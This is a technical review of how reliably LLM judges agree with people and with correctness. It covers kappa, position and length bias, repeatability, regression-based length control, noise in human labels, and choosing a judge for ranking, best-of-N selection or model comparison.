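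**The gap between raw agreement and kappa.** On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, and the gap equals the judge's error rate. The next table compares that prediction with the average gap for all 21 judges.

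| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap predicted from chance, in points | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 | 10 |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 | 24 |
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 | 39 |

The prediction holds for the two benchmarks where one answer is always better but fails for MT-Bench, where people could call a tie. Norman and colleagues say that MT-Bench has three balanced verdicts and a chance level of about one third. This makes the gap harder to explain, because chance agreement is lower with three verdicts than with two. At that chance level, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77.

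The likely reason for Gemini's 34-point gap between raw agreement and kappa is that raw agreement leaves out human ties. If kappa includes them, a kappa of 0.51 with a chance level of one third corresponds to 67% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. If so, about half of the gap comes from including human ties (85% to 67%) and the other half from correcting for chance (67% to 0.51). 85% agreement on MT-Bench is still less impressive than it sounds, but much of the problem is that the judges and the humans disagree about ties.

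Some judges' ranks by kappa differed greatly between benchmarks. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places and the main text as 15. The published kappas support 15, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The exact number matters little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than a point of kappa on average, and JudgeBench has only 350 items. The three judges just above Llama on JudgeBench are within one standard error of it, roughly 0.05 kappa. But Llama's fall from the top quarter of the table to the bottom quarter is much too large to be chance.

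### Order effects and repeatability

Norman and colleagues define position bias as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer shown first and each pair appears in both orders. Values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Judges from the same developer could differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Some of these values are larger than the definition seems to allow. If a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders, it gives 200 verdicts. When it prefers the same answer both times, that answer wins once from first place and once from second, so the pair adds nothing to the bias. Qwen reversed itself on about 19 pairs in 100. Even if it chose the answer shown first both times on all 19, that position would win 81 + 38 = 119 times out of 200, for a bias of 0.095, which is half the reported value. Without ties, a judge's position bias cannot be more than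 half its reversal rate, but it is for 9 of the 17 judges with both figures.

The simplest explanation is that the published figures are double what the formula gives. Four judges have a published position bias within 0.01 of their reversal rate, as they would if nearly all their reversals favoured the same position. Ties could also explain the discrepancy if each counted as a failure to pick the first answer, but the figure would then partly measure how often a judge calls ties. If the published values are doubled, halving them keeps the judges in the same order but leaves none above the 0.10 that Norman and colleagues treat as severe.

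Their main point about repeatability doesn't depend on that threshold. Eight of the 17 judges had a repeatability above 0.95, including Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest repeatability and the strongest position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless, which easily explains what Norman and colleagues call a paradox.

Repeatability is more informative when combined with the reversal rate. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B reversed about the same share of verdicts when the order changed, 18% and 19%. Based on the published figures, two identical runs would disagree on roughly 11% of comparisons for MiniMax and about 1% for Qwen. Most of MiniMax's reversals would probably have happened even if the order had stayed the same, and its position bias is low. Almost all of Qwen's reversals came from the order. Taking the majority verdict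 of several runs would therefore help with MiniMax, but rerunning Qwen in the same order would produce the same mistakes.

The median reversal rate was also higher on harder material, rising from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench, only about 2%. An audit on easy pairs can therefore badly understate the order effect on hard ones.

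RewardBench's standard loading program for judges that write out a verdict always puts the better answer first. With this order, a judge that always chose the first answer would have 100% raw agreement, and every judge's kappa would be zero because the human verdict never varies. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of no more than 0.05 on this benchmark, but with the order randomised, they ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

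High repeatability also depends on the settings. All these runs used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output least random. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at that temperature and as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Repeating a run in the same month also can't show whether a developer will later change the model without changing its name.

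Scores for single answers can also be repeatable but wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average score compared with people | +23.0 | +9.5 |
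| Correlation with human scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores. Overscoring alone would not change a ranking, because adding 23 points to every system's score leaves the order the same. The weak correlations are more worrying, since they mean the judges often disagreed with people about which answers were better. On mathematics questions, Llama's correlation with the human scores was only 0.03.

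The overscoring may not have been uniform either. The answers all came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, run at three temperatures. Llama's average error was 32 points on the low-temperature answers and 24 on the high-temperature ones. If most of that error was overscoring, Llama would favour the low-temperature version in a comparison of the two. Tiwari shows that a judge can be highly repeatable and still judge poorly, but tested only two small judges on one model's answers, so the results don't show how common this is among stronger judges.

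### Why one study finds almost no length bias and another finds a lot

Norman and colleagues tested for length bias using unedited answers. For each judge, they correlated the verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers in each MT-Bench comparison. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, at least with their prompt.

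A few days before the end of November 2026, a very different result appeared. Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, a study from Yonsei University and Microsoft, look for biases in three steps:

1. They collect cases where judges and people disagree, and search these for features that might have misled the judge. This ties the list of biases to human preferences, whereas earlier audits started from a list drawn up in advance.
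2. They take cases where judge and people agree, edit the answers to change one feature, and measure how far the judge's decisions shift.
3. They use regression to subtract the estimated effect from the judge's verdicts, without retraining the judge.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the study's first step used 1,830 cases from five public datasets. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6% on average, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and narrative structure 7.9%. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

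Soumik also edited answers, and got a third result:

| Study | Measure of GPT-4o's response to length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Correlation between length difference and verdict | 0.003 |
| Soumik | Net preference for expanded answers | −0.04 |
| Koo and colleagues | Verdicts reversed when length changed | 36.6% |

Across naturally occurring answers, the correlation between a judge's verdicts and answer length mixes the judge's length bias with any real link between length and quality. Suppose that in 100 pairs of unequal length, people prefer the shorter answer 60 times and the longer one 40 times, perhaps because the weaker model tends to write longer answers. A judge agrees with people on all 40 pairs where they prefer the longer answer and on 50 of the other 60, so it picks the longer answer exactly half the time. Its verdicts show no correlation with length,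 yet all 10 of its errors favor the longer answer. A judge with no length bias would have shown a negative correlation here, so the judge's correlation should be compared with the human correlation on the same pairs rather than with zero.

Norman and colleagues' correlations also look suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, even a judge that ignores length completely would have a correlation with a standard error of about 0.02. It is surprising that all 21 correlations came so close to zero and to each other, even though judges reading the same answers should get similar values. A mistake in handling the swapped answers could produce this. If a program reversed the answers but kept the original length difference, the length effects in the two orders would cancel out, however strongly a judge favored long answers.

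Editing answers measures the judge's response to length directly, but the results can be too high. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list may add points that the original lacked, which would justify some changed verdicts. It may also change the answer more than real models' answers differ from each other. Koo and colleagues' 36.6% adds together reversals towards longer and shorter answers, whereas these would cancel out in Soumik's −0.04. The net effect matters for rankings because length bias favours the wordier model only if the judge prefers longer answers overall.

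Other judges did have a net preference on length. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred the expanded answers, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred the shorter ones, at −0.12. Switching judges could therefore change which of two models benefits from the length of its answers.

The evidence of a real problem is stronger for lists, because Soumik's results on markdown agree with Koo and colleagues' results on list formatting. If GPT-4o's 39.4% were the right value of r in the earlier formula, Ash's use of lists would move the margin by about 20 points. The true effect is probably smaller, for the reasons just given, but even half that shift would decide many close comparisons. EconoTimes notes that the difference in style between models can also grow, because models trained against a judge that rewards long, heavily structured answers may learn to write them.

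### Correcting for length by regression

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in 2024, appears to be the first public benchmark to use regression to correct for a judge's preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval has a judge compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Before this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own baseline answers ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be wordy.

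The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

log-odds of beating the baseline = strength + φ × length difference + adjustment for the instruction's difficulty.

The regression scales the length difference so that very long answers don't dominate. After estimating φ, the benchmark sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. This narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under different instructions to 41.9–51.6% and raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

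The regression uses only verdicts and lengths, so it can't distinguish a bias toward length from a good reason to prefer a longer answer. For example, when Soumik cut answers short, all the judges correctly preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

Suppose a model and the baseline are equal except that the model's answers are longer, which raises its log-odds of winning by 0.8. Of that, 0.3 comes from covering points that the baseline misses, and 0.5 from the judge's preference for longer answers.

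| Win rate | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 0.8 | 69% |
| Judge with no taste for length | 0.3 | 57% |
| After length control | 0 | 50% |

The raw figure is 12 points too high for the model, and the corrected figure is 7 points too low. Length control reduces the error here, but it also removes a real advantage, and a model that was better only because it was more thorough would get no credit for it. If the judge had no bias toward longer answers, the correction would only make the estimate less accurate.

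Human votes on the same answers would help separate the two. A builder could fit the same regression to the votes and remove only the part of φ that people don't share, which in this example would leave the correct 57%. This assumes the voters' own taste for length is legitimate. The alternative is to estimate the effect from edits, as Koo and colleagues do. Their correction undid about 31.8% of the verdict changes the biases had caused.

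## How far human labels can serve as the reference

Sign accuracy and the Favi-Score both count a judge's verdict as an error if it differs from the human one. But people often disagree about which answer is better, and sometimes they prefer a wrong answer, so a verdict counted as an error may not be the judge's mistake.

### Noise limits even a perfect judge

Suppose there are no ties and most people would pick the better answer in every comparison, but any one voter picks the other with probability η. A perfect judge then agrees with a single vote 1 − η of the time, and two voters agree with each other with probability

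(1 − η)² + η².

In the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, people agreed with each other 81% of the time when ties were left out. That implies an error rate η of about 10.6% in human votes, so even a perfect judge would match only about 89% of them. GPT-4 matched 85%, which would mean it picked the better answer about 94% of the time.

The cap on a judge's agreement with human votes is lower if the disagreement among people is concentrated in some of the comparisons. If people were unanimous on 62% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 38%, they would agree with each other 81% of the time, and the best possible judge would also match only 81% of votes. Estimating the cap more precisely requires several votes per comparison, and Arena battles have just one.

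Noisy votes also distort the Favi-Score. Suppose Ash is really better than Birch in 60 of 100 comparisons, and 10% of the votes are random mistakes. The expected vote is 58 to 42. A perfect judge prefers Ash 60 to 40 and is counted as making ten errors, six helping Ash and four helping Birch, for a score of (20 − 16) / 10 = 0.4. Random errors by voters therefore make a perfect judge appear to favour the stronger system, whereas a judge's own random errors appear to favour the weaker one. This could explain some of the decisiveness that Gera and colleagues measured.

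### A skewed pool of raters

Random mistakes don't change the expected winner, but a skewed pool of raters can. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. Sixty percent of voters rank them from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 60 to 40, so a Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts a first and f last.

Suppose a benchmark builder recruits too many raters from the minority, so that they make up 60% of the pool. The human ranking would reverse. A judge that matched the whole population's 60–40 splits would have a system-level sign accuracy of 0% and a tau of −1, and its margin would differ from the raters' by 40 points on every pair. Correcting the judge with labels from this pool would replace the right ranking with the wrong one, and collecting more labels would make the builder more confident in the wrong one.

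Even labels from a representative pool can hide that a large minority prefers a particular model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes two populations of voters that give exactly the same 60–40 splits. Model f comes last on both leaderboards, although 40% of voters in one population rank it first and every voter in the other ranks it fourth.

### Pooled ratings can flatter a judge

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one, such as the median, and check the judge against that. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses three datasets that other researchers had used this way. The datasets contain 1,163 summaries of computer code with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change to code) with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of code rated for readability by nine people.

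The median of several people's ratings is less noisy than a single rating, because one odd opinion barely moves it. A judge compared with the median therefore has an easier target than people compared with one another. He and colleagues made the targets comparable by holding out each person in turn and measuring that person's agreement with the median of the others. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha.

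| Task and judge | Judge with median | People with each other | Held-out person with median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How well a commit message explains why, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| How well it explains what changed, GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The judge does better than people in the first two rows under the usual comparison. With the matched target, it does worse than people in all three, although the readability gap could be due to chance and the "why" gap is tiny.

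He and colleagues also grouped items by how closely the raters agreed. These are the results for "why":

| Ratings of the message | Share of messages | GPT-4 with median | Held-out person with median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six the same | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Within one point | 29% | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 does as well as a person only on the messages that people dispute. Even there, its small lead is not statistically significant.

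Grouping items by how much raters disagree creates its own problem, because the judge is compared with the same raters whose scores define the groups. On items selected because those raters disagreed, almost any outside rater will look good beside them. On code summaries that got three different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43. When He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries were disputed, that person led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

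The same selection also inflates human agreement where raters are unanimous, because it is 1.00 there by construction. When only the other five raters defined the unanimous group for "why", the held-out rater's agreement was 0.76, and GPT-4 was still significantly worse.

For a single overall figure, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, let D be the judge's average distance from the human ratings, C the average distance between people, and R the average distance of a random scorer from the people. Then

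HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C),

where the weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative. A random scorer gets 0 and the human reference is 1. If three people all give 5 on a five-point scale and the random scorer uses each score equally often, R is 2 and C is 0. A judge that gives 4 has a D of 1 and closes half of the gap. Disputed items get little weight, so the half of the commit messages with the widest disagreement on "why" contribute only 17% of the total.

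GPT-4 scored 0.87 on "why" and 0.75 on "what". But HCA takes its weights from the same ratings that set the human reference, so items on which people happened to agree count for more. A new rater exactly as good as the others would tend to score below 1, which makes HCA slightly unfair to judges.

Stronger models did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the median more closely than the original study's best judge in at most four of nine comparisons.

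### Items with more than one defensible rating

A rater could sometimes defend more than one rating for the same item, for example when the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing raters to choose one answer in these cases hides information and can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge.

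Suppose 20% of people think a comment is clearly toxic, 50% think it clearly isn't, and 30% think either answer is defensible. If the last group splits evenly, 35% of people answer "toxic". A judge that reaches these three conclusions at the same rates, but always answers "toxic" when either answer is defensible, gives that answer 50% of the time and looks much too strict.

Suppose 35% of people find a second comment clearly toxic and 65% find it clearly harmless. If forced to choose one label, they would split the same way as on the first comment. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to know that 50% of people would accept that label for the first comment and only 35% for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can't be recovered from forced choices unless every possible set of defensible answers has its own option.

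When a rater could defend both answers to a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option is enough to record that. Preference ratings need a bigger change, because the labels a rater finds defensible could be any of seven combinations of win, tie and loss. A tie option doesn't solve this, since judging two responses equally good is different from being able to defend either one as better.

Their remedy is to have people and judges mark every rating they consider reasonable, then compare how often each group accepts each rating. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges with this method, but seventh with forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first with forced choices, but its decisions about toxicity were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 tasks and nine LLMs, the usual method selected judges up to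 31% worse than those their method selected.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace a rater

Agreement figures don't say how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the question into a pass-or-fail test:

1. At least three people and the LLM rate the same 50 to 100 items, chosen at random.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
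3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM. Draws count towards both.
4. A t-test checks whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the cost of human work.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

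Suppose that on 100 items the LLM does better than one of three people on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The LLM then does at least as well as the person on 80% of items, and the person does at least as well as the LLM on 85%. With ε at 0.20, the LLM wins (p = 0.006), even though it did slightly worse. With ε at 0.15, the p-value is 0.047, which is not low enough after the correction. The verdict can therefore depend on how much the researcher thinks human labour costs, which is unrelated to the judge's quality.

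Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs and four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination of LLM and prompting method passed on nine of them. This count is generous, because trying more combinations makes it more likely that one will pass. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people rated different items. It replaces one of several human ratings with the LLM's and tests whether agreement within the group stays about as high. LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups.

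Neither test shows which system benefits from a judge's errors. In the example, the LLM could have overrated the same system on all 20 items where it did worse, and the result would be the same.

### Two votes that changed the top model

Human rankings can be fragile even when they rest on many votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. On a Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) made the top two models swap places.

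Both were versions of GPT-4, and in the two votes one of them lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, an unexpected result changes the scores more than an expected one, so a model's score falls most when it loses to a very weak model.

| Source of preferences | Removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
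| MT-Bench, people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |

The ranking from LLM judgments was more robust than the one from human judgments on Chatbot Arena but less robust on MT-Bench, so Huang and colleagues conclude that neither source is systematically more robust. They suggest that MT-Bench is more robust than Chatbot Arena because it has expert raters and carefully designed questions.

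This is a worst-case test. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter, and the share of votes that must be removed to change the top rank depends heavily on how close the top two models are. The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the first two models were almost tied. A judge that reverses them has hardly made a mistake, but system-level sign accuracy counts this as much as reversing a large lead. Leaving out pairs that people can't reliably separate, as Kocmi and colleagues did for translation, avoids this problem.

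### Preference as the target, or as a sign of quality

He et al. want judges that can stand in for human evaluators, so they treat human judgment as the target. This makes sense for qualities such as readability, which depend on readers. There may be no fact that could prove a reader's preference wrong, although a rater can still be careless or unrepresentative.

Human preference is weaker evidence when an answer can be right or wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. They warn that people under time pressure may choose the more plausible or longer answer to a hard problem.

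The choice of reference can decide whether a judge looks biased. Suppose Birch gives the only correct answer in 20 of 100 comparisons, and voters wrongly prefer Ash's answer in 10 of those. A judge that prefers Birch's answer in all 20 and otherwise agrees with the voters makes 10 correct verdicts that count as errors against the votes. Each is a full reversal in Birch's favour, so the judge's Favi-Score has the maximum size of 2.

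JudgeBench uses correctness as the reference instead of human labels. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer. The same model wrote both, so differences in style give a judge little help.

GPT-4o chose correctly in 51% of cases with a simple prompt, which Tan and colleagues call no better than random guessing. But they count a judge as wrong if its choice changes with the order of the answers, and a judge guessing at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. GPT-4o therefore did poorly, but better than chance.

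Judges have since improved greatly on JudgeBench. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven recent judges score between 67% and 94% on JudgeBench but only between 59% and 66% on Arena-Expert, a set of human votes. The lower scores may reflect noisy votes, voters' preferences that the judges don't share, or errors that voters missed, and the agreement figures don't show which explanation is right. JudgeBench also can't be used to test whether a judge favours one system over another, because one model wrote every answer.

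### Do preference rankings match accuracy?

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, first by accuracy and then using a judge that couldn't see the correct answers. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, read two answers at a time and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a ranking.

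| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models in a different order from accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 12 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 26 of 351 (7%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 6 of 78 (8%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

The SimpleQA result is impressive because the judge itself answered only 4.9% of those questions correctly. When it marked answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, 38% of the pairs came out in the wrong order.

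In about 58% of all comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. Yet these comparisons alone gave a fairly good ranking, with an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons. One reason is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. Answers with echo were more often wrong, and judges disliked them. In an experiment with the judge o3, adding echo to an answer cut its chance of being chosen from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both were wrong. When only one was right, echo had no clear effect.

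A judge's superficial preference can make the ranking more accurate when the feature it penalizes is more common in worse models. That correlation could disappear if developers trained their models to win comparisons. A model that learned to stop repeating itself would rise in the ranking without answering more questions correctly. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained this way.

They also left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which removed some of the pairs that are hardest to rank. All the preferences came from LLMs asked about correctness. The results support using such judges on questions with definite answers, but they don't show that human votes track accuracy, or that either human or LLM preferences track quality in open-ended work.

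## When the measures conflict: choosing a judge for a purpose

Suppose a builder tests two judges against the same human reference. Judge A agrees with people on 85% of comparisons and has a Favi-Score of 0.9 towards one developer's models. Judge B agrees on only 70% but has a Favi-Score of 0.1 towards the same developer. Multiplying each judge's error rate by its Favi-Score gives the shift in the margin, which is 13.5 points for A and 3 points for B, so the better judge depends on the job.

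### Two judges, three uses

Say people compare the developer's model with a close rival 4,000 times, never call a tie, and prefer the rival by 8 points.

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for the developer's model | 1,840 | 2,110 | 1,900 |
| Wins for the rival | 2,160 | 1,890 | 2,100 |
| Lead | Rival by 8 points | Developer's model by 5.5 | Rival by 5 |
| Errors that help the developer's model | – | 435 | 630 |
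| Errors that help the rival | – | 165 | 570 |

For ranking these two models, B is safer. It names the right winner, while A names the wrong one.

Suppose an app generates an answer with each model and shows the user whichever one the judge prefers. A picks the better answer 3,400 times and B only 2,800 times. Even when the rival's answer is better, which is where A's bias toward the developer's model does the most harm, A picks it 80% of the time and B 71%, so A makes fewer errors in the developer's favour. B ranks the models correctly only because its many errors nearly cancel out, which doesn't help a user who sees one answer.

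The third use is comparing a new version of the developer's model with the old one. If A favours both versions equally, its bias cancels out, and only random errors shrink the measured margin. A then measures a true lead of 10 points as 7 points, and B measures it as 4. Distinguishing that lead from chance takes about 800 comparisons with A and 2,400 with B. But if A's bias is actually towards bulleted lists, and the new version writes more of them, the bias won't cancel out, because A will favour the new version over the old.

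### High agreement, poor choices

A's 85% is useful to the app only if it holds among the answers A has to choose between. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Eddie Landesberg, March 2026) tests a similar assumption. In best-of-N selection, a program generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

Landesberg used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score that came with the dataset, and Landesberg took that score as given.

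Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which many teams would accept. But GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Its recovery, the share of the improvement from random choice to perfect selection that its picks achieved, was 21%.

Overall correlation can be decent even when selection is this poor, because some prompts are easier than others. All four answers to an easy prompt tend to be good, and a judge that gives them all high scores will agree with the reference without knowing which is best. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

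The overall correlation is the sum of a part from differences between prompts and a part from differences within them:

r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19).

With r_within at 0.27, the second part is 0.06, so differences between prompts account for 0.41 of the 0.47. By the same arithmetic, a judge that gave all four answers GPT-5's average score for that prompt would have an overall correlation of about 0.48, slightly higher than GPT-5's own. Its choices among the four answers would be random.

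Easy comparisons also inflate the figures. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

Landesberg also ran five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
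| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, so it was a good guide to which of them to pick, even though it poorly predicted how useful a judge would be.

Direct comparison resolves most of the ties that scoring creates. It raised GPT-5's recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, though 500 of those pairs included an unhelpful answer. But it did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget.

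### Keeping only the consistent verdicts

Audits have found judges that are highly repeatable but badly biased. Builders without human labels often rely on repeatability anyway, keeping only the verdicts a model gives consistently. They give up coverage in the hope of gaining precision.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how good a bargain this is. On a graduate computer science course, 53 people ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question on two hard exams, producing 265,000 answers. The models were answering questions, not judging, but a judge that checks correctness draws on the same knowledge. These are two of the results on GPQA Diamond, where "consistent" means that at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer:

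| Model | Majority answer right, all questions | Consistent questions | Majority answer right on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

Someone choosing by repeatability would pick GPT-4.1, the less accurate of the two. Filtering would then hardly help, because GPT-4.1 repeats its wrong answers almost as reliably as its right ones. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record model versions, so the results mix differences between prompts with differences between runs, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cautions. In a small re-run with one prompt and fixed versions, Ding again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate.

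Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, reworded, reordered and translated financial exam questions for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, compared with 90% of all answers. By their counts, the error rate was 5.8% among highly consistent answers and 34% among the rest, so keeping only the highly consistent answers cuts the overall error rate of 8.7% by a third. In 78% of the errors that remain, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so more runs would not reveal the mistake.

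Filtering out unstable verdicts suits a builder who can send the discarded cases to people. It suits a leaderboard less well, because those verdicts probably include many of the close comparisons that decide the ranking. Han and Kim's rule that two judges must agree had a similar drawback, since much of its gain in precision came with a large loss of coverage.

### Ties and forced choices

The app has to show one answer, so a tie forces it to pick at random. A judge with even a slight ability to tell the answers apart should therefore choose one. In an audit, a forced choice can produce a false result. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés. When ties were allowed, seven models declared a tie on at least 94% of pairs. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked the résumé shown first, and the results suggested severe ethnic bias, with a selection rate only 0.39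 times that of the Anglo comparison group. The apparent bias disappeared when ties were allowed. But near-universal ties would also hide a weak preference, so its disappearance doesn't prove that the models had none.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a judge to select between answers but lets it report no preference, because two answers can be equally right or equally wrong and forcing a choice would add noise. If the judge's preference changes when the order of the answers is swapped, the program picks a winner at random.

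Instructions meant to remove a bias can also produce too many ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. Without them, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 50.5% of pairs that people found nearly equal, and the strictest version cut this to zero. Judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was wrong. But when both answers were right and one had a gap in its reasoning, strict instructions turned some correct choices into ties, although two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

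A strict instruction is therefore fine for catching wrong answers but risky for ranking good ones. Removing the citations before comparing the answers avoided this problem. Judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases, though this method required twice as many calls.

### Length correction and lost signal

Length control can't tell a judge's bias from real quality, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that no number of comparisons will separate the two when every answer has its own unknown quality. Leaving out the effect of order, their model is

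log-odds that the judge prefers a to b = (θ_a − θ_b) + c(x_a − x_b),

where θ is quality, x is length or elaboration, and c is the judge's taste for it. Add δx to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c, and every prediction stays the same. The correction has to assume something, usually that longer answers are no better on average.

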